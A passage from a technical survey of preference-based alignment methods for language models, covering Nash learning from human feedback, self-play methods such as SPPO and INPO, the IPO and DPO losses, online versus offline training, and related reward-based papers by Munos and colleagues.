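Several groups kept the game but replaced the training algorithm. Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed SPO, which trains by self-play on comparisons without fitting a reward model. In simulated control tasks where preferences followed a true reward, SPO matched or beat a method that learned a reward model. With noisy preferences, it did as well in only some tasks, perhaps because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

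SPO relies on general reinforcement learning algorithms, which are hard to run stably on large language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which turns each round into a simpler fitting problem. The model writes several answers, a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in line with its win rate. Starting from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, SPPO reached a 38.77% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, after correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

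Zhang and colleagues' method, INPO, doesn't need to estimate those win rates or sample from a mixture. It fits the policy directly to pairs of its own answers, each labelled with a winner, while keeping the policy close to both the reference policy and its previous version. INPO reached 42.6% on the same benchmark, also with a model based on Llama-3-8B, but the two groups started from differently trained versions, so the four-point gap can't be attributed to the methods alone.

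Self-play can still be unstable. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that SPPO often collapses quickly without extra calibration. Its calibrated version modestly raised the Llama-3-8B result, from 38.77% to 40.95%.

These benchmark results are weak evidence of whether the models are near an equilibrium, because AlpacaEval measures the win rate against one fixed opponent. A policy could score highly on it and still lose badly to another policy.

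### Faster convergence and current work

Nash-MD's distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 1/(τ²N), where N is the number of preference queries. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a rate of (1+2τ)^(−N/2)/τ. With τ = 0.1 and 100 queries, ignoring constant factors, the expression for Nash-MD equals 1 and the one for the new method is about 0.001. Each round of the new method computes an improved opponent and then updates the policy against it, much as in Munos's 2020 work on games. The new method's rate doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which matters for language.

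A later version of the paper, retitled *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, tests a practical method related to this one on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. That method beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3% of the time. Both of these rivals train on fresh comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of the test because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing code, mostly because of the mixture sampling that Nash-MD's theorem relies on.

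The KL penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium, so other theorists have tried to remove it. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) bounds the gap from equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T for INPO's averaged policy. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that the last policy of an unpenalised method eventually converges exponentially fast, provided some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. That condition seems unrealistic for language models, because it requires every possible answer, including gibberish, to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy.

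In 2026 Koriyama and Liang proposed a penalised method whose convergence speed depends on how far preferences depart from what scores can express. It converges fast only if the step size matches that departure, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to diffusion models, which generate images. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses how to find informative answers to compare, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) moves the search for an equilibrium to when the model answers.

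The language-model experiments described here used research models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading assistants. They don't show whether any company has used Nash learning in a deployed product.

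## Training directly on comparisons, with stored or fresh answers

Nash-MD needs a preference model and a steady supply of newly written answers. A less demanding method is to train the policy directly on recorded comparisons, as DPO does, and Munos and his coauthors also worked on this. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) examined what RLHF and DPO maximise. The paper, which lists Munos last of seven authors, first appeared in October 2023, two months before the Nash learning paper.

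### One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

The paper's general objective, ΨPO, is

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), with y from π and y' from ν) − τ KL(π, μ)

Here ν is the policy that generated the answers in the dataset, and it may differ from the reference policy μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much credit a policy gets for each level of preference.

One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y' are r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF, and therefore as DPO.

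Log-odds magnify differences between win rates near 0% or 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds as much reward as raising it from 99% to about 99.3%, and a win rate of 100% gives infinite reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues find this flaw in DPO. If one answer always wins, no finite KL penalty can offset the infinite reward for choosing it.

Suppose a prompt has two answers that μ and ν each pick equally often, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer probability 1, whatever the value of τ.

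The paper's alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), leaves the preference probability unchanged by setting Ψ(q) = q. It maximises the average win rate against the answers in the dataset. In the two-answer case, the first answer wins 3/4 of the time and the second wins 1/4, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. The log of the ratio between their probabilities in the optimal policy is the difference between these win rates divided by τ, or 1/(2τ). The first answer therefore gets a probability of about 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

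The same formulas give the optimum when people disagree. The table shows how often each method's ideal policy gives the first answer.

| People who prefer the first answer | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 52.1% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 51.2% |

With a heavy penalty, DPO's policy jumps from 61% to 100% when the last 1% of people change their minds. IPO's barely moves.

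Unanimous records are common even when people disagree, because developers collect few comparisons per pair. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all agree 52% of the time. In a small simulation with three answers and one comparison per pair, DPO converged to always giving the answer that had won both its comparisons, at every penalty weight τ the researchers tried. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was heavy.

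In theory RLHF shares this flaw, since it has the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the data, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Developers can recover some of it by stopping DPO early, which makes the flaw a tendency they have to manage. The paper has no language-model experiments to show how serious the flaw is.

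One of its simulations is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The paper reports that, given four answers with partly circular preferences, DPO picks one that beats a single rival 99% of the time, while IPO picks one that beats every rival 75% of the time. But if every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by average win rate. IPO's pick averages about 69% and DPO's about 50%, so exact DPO should also choose IPO's pick.

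### The IPO loss and its limits

To train on stored data, IPO needs a loss that it can compute from one recorded pair. For a winner w and a loser l, let

h = log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(μ(w)/μ(l))

This measures how much further the policy favours the winner than the reference policy does. IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2τ))²

At τ = 0.1 the target for h is 5, so the policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser should be about 148 times the reference policy's. If h goes above 5, the loss rises and training brings h back down. DPO's loss, −log σ(τh), keeps falling as h grows, so a pair with a unanimous result always pushes h higher.

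IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it departs less from scoring than Nash learning does, because it still ranks answers by a single number, their average win rate against ν. That ranking depends on which answers the developers happened to compare. In the earlier example with three groups of people and equal sampling, IPO puts y1 first, as RLHF does.

Its guarantee of a unique optimum requires the dataset to cover every answer the reference policy can give. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data compare only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the probability of the third. A real dataset omits nearly every possible answer, so the probabilities the policy gives to the missing ones depend on how the neural network generalises.

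### A family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, another paper with Munos among its authors, treat learning from comparisons as a classification problem. Given two answers, the task is to predict which one won, and h serves as the prediction. Statisticians have a long list of convex losses for such problems, and three of them give existing methods:

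| Method | Loss | What happens once h is large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βh)) | Keeps pushing h up, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | Stops pushing |
| IPO | (βh − 1)² | Pushes h back down |

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is a method from Google researchers. The weight β corresponds to τ, up to a constant factor. Other classification losses give methods that nobody had tried.

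Near the start of training, when the policy has hardly changed, all the smooth losses behave like IPO. Each has a part that raises h and a part that penalises h². This penalty resembles the KL penalty, but it measures drift on the stored answers rather than on answers the policy itself writes. A policy can therefore drift far on answers outside the dataset with little effect on its training loss. On a summarisation task, the two penalties changed together when β was large but not when it was small.

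Tang and colleagues then compared the losses, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Each loss reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL distance from the starting model. The best penalty weight, β, was about 1 for IPO and about 10 for DPO. This weakens the practical case against DPO considerably, because a developer who tunes β seems to get about the same result from either loss.

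### Stored answers against fresh ones

If the loss matters little, the source of the answers might matter more. Offline training, which uses a fixed set of compared answers, is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs no reward model or sampling from the policy, and it runs like ordinary supervised learning. In the experiments on online IPO described below, offline runs used half as many chips as online ones.

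One could also expect online training to add little, because a preference model usually labels the fresh answers, and that model learned from the same stored comparisons. The labels therefore add no new human judgement, whereas fresh experience in ordinary reinforcement learning provides new information about the world.

Tang, Guo, Munos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons to stand in for human raters, then used it to relabel four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained offline policies directly on the relabelled data. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same data and used it to judge answers from the current policy. Both methods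 used the IPO loss, and the policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. It gave better answers at the same KL distance from the starting model, and its peak performance was higher, though only slightly for harmlessness and chat. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse with more training, as they exploited errors in what they had learned from.

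They tested five explanations.

- **Coverage.** Perhaps online training simply sees more varied answers. The researchers saved everything an online run had produced, shuffled it and trained offline on it. This helped little except on chat. The same data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- **Quality.** Perhaps the stored answers were too poor. Training offline on pairs from a finished online policy produced only a slight improvement over the starting model, and a policy far worse than the one that wrote the data.
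- **Accuracy.** Perhaps offline policies are bad at telling good answers from bad. The preference models were indeed more accurate, at 70–90% on their training data against 60–70% for offline policies. But online policies scored below 50% on the same stored pairs and still wrote better answers.
- **The loss.** Perhaps learning from contrasts between answers is the problem. The gap mostly survived when both sides simply imitated the winner of each pair, although here the shuffled online data closed it.
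- **Scale.** Perhaps larger policies would not need fresh answers. Going up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly and did not remove it.

Offline training also made the recorded winners less likely, though it reduced the probability of the losers even more. This lowers the loss, which depends only on the difference between the two, but the probability they lose has to go to other answers, which may not be in the dataset.

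Offline training did work better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, which makes the data resemble the first stage of an online run. Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is what matters, but they can't fully explain why. Their theory predicts that offline training should improve on the policy that generated the data, but the quality experiment contradicts this. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that the data cover every possible answer.

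The comparison holds KL distance fixed and ignores computing cost, so a developer can't use it to find the best policy for a given computing budget. It also replaces human labellers with a neural network from the same family as the preference models, which may be easier to imitate than real labellers.

### Online IPO and the Nash equilibrium

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that fresh answers also change what IPO is looking for. Offline IPO's optimum is

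π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ)

Online IPO uses the same loss but draws both answers from the current policy and has a preference model compare them. At a point where training settles, ν equals π, so the formula becomes the one for the Nash equilibrium of the penalised preference game. The average update is also the same as in self-play, up to a constant factor. Munos and his coauthors had therefore derived the same policy in two ways, one of which did not start from a game.

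Online DPO generally lacks this property. With two possible answers, it settles on the equilibrium only if people are split exactly 50–50.

The paper also introduces IPO-MD, which draws both answers from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for the opponent. If the reference policy's share β stays fixed, IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG settle at the same policy, which is not quite the equilibrium of the original game. The mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a penalty weight of τ/(1 − β), which is about 14% higher than τ when β = 0.125.

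Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods, all of them online, on summarising news articles. They used 770-million-parameter policies, with PaLM 2 as judge, and ran each method three times.

| Method | Win rate over RLHF | Online IPO's win rate over it |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | – |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| SLiC | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 60.8% |

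The two IPO methods were indistinguishable from each other and clearly better than the rest. All five methods probably look better against RLHF than they are, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its win rate against the RLHF policy, though they used separate prompts for the final test.

The results also don't show that getting closer to an equilibrium makes better summaries. Nash-MD-PG aims at nearly the same kind of policy as online IPO, but lost to it 62% of the time. The optimisation may explain the difference, since IPO learns from both answers in each pair, which can make its updates less noisy. Online IPO did best with a penalty weight of τ = 1. At that weight, the equilibrium formula can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. An exact equilibrium would therefore stay close to the starting model, so a policy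 that beats RLHF 79% of the time has probably not reached it.

In the same experiments, online DPO and IPO did much better than their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues note that the set-up favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

### Does the gap persist?

Later work mostly confirms that fresh answers help, and adds that they needn't be perfectly fresh. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared offline, online and "semi-online" training, in which the model that writes the answers is updated only periodically. On both mathematics and open-ended instructions, semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. This agrees with the finding that a little shuffling is harmless. It also means a developer can collect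 answers in batches and keep much of the simplicity of offline training.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that fitting a reward model first can take far fewer comparisons than DPO if the true reward depends on only a few features of an answer. But the ranking of RLHF, DPO and online DPO changes with what the reward model and the policy can each represent, so there is no general theorem that online training is better.

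The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presents DPO, an offline method, as a standard alignment technique, alongside supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

### Learning from single ratings

Each comparison requires someone to read two answers to the same prompt, but chatbot users more often leave a thumbs up or down on a single answer. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which Munos coauthored, proposes Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for these single-answer ratings.

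DRO uses the same expression for an answer's reward as DPO, τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant. With only one answer the constant doesn't cancel, so DRO learns it, as V, together with the policy, by minimising

½ (r(y) − V − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)))²

If two equally likely answers have ratings of 1 and 0, and τ = 1, then V is 0.62 and the better answer's log-ratio is 0.38. This gives the better answer a probability of 73%, exactly as in RLHF.

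In tests on T5 models, DRO beat Kahneman-Tversky optimization, another method that trains on answers rated one at a time. Unlike the methods in the other papers, though, DRO can't learn circular preferences, because they can't appear in data where each answer has its own score. Two users may also mean different things by a thumbs up.

### Rewards again in the Meta papers

dblp's bibliography lists six preprints by Munos from the first three months of 2025. Four of them concern reinforcement learning for language models or other sequence models, and all four maximise a reward. Often this is a check on whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. For such tasks the objection about circular preferences has little force, because one answer is right and another wrong.

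*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for the way developers will use it. If they plan to draw k answers and keep the best, it trains for the quality of the best answer rather than the average. The method credits each answer with how much it raises the group's maximum, so a correct program earns credit only if every other program in its group fails. On code generation, this clearly improved the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes later refinements of this approach and extends it to other goals, such as the average of the top few answers.

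*Learning to Chain-of-Thought with Jensen's Evidence Lower Bound* (Tang, Wang and Munos, 2025) presents a method for training on data that can't be checked automatically, such as long proofs. The method rewards a model's reasoning for making a known reference answer more probable. On proofs, it made the reference answers more probable than supervised fine-tuning did.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies training on answers from an older policy. The algorithm raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its reward r(y) minus a baseline V that developers choose. The paper proves that the policy improves if V is below the older policy's average reward. A higher baseline puts more weight on penalizing bad answers, which is safe with fresh answers but can make training collapse with old ones. Experiments on language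 models solving mathematics problems showed the same pattern. This result is in some tension with DPO and IPO, which lower the probability of one stored answer for every one they raise.

Some of the preference work carries over to later papers. *RL-finetuning LLMs from On- and Off-policy Data with a Single Algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity as DRO. At the optimum, r(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) is equal for every answer to a prompt, regardless of which policy generated it, so a policy can learn from old and new answers together. These papers still address stale data and penalise distance from a reference policy, but they don't use the preference model or the equilibrium. The December 2025 paper by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues returns to comparisons and games, training an attacking and a defending model against each other with rewards from pairwise judgements.
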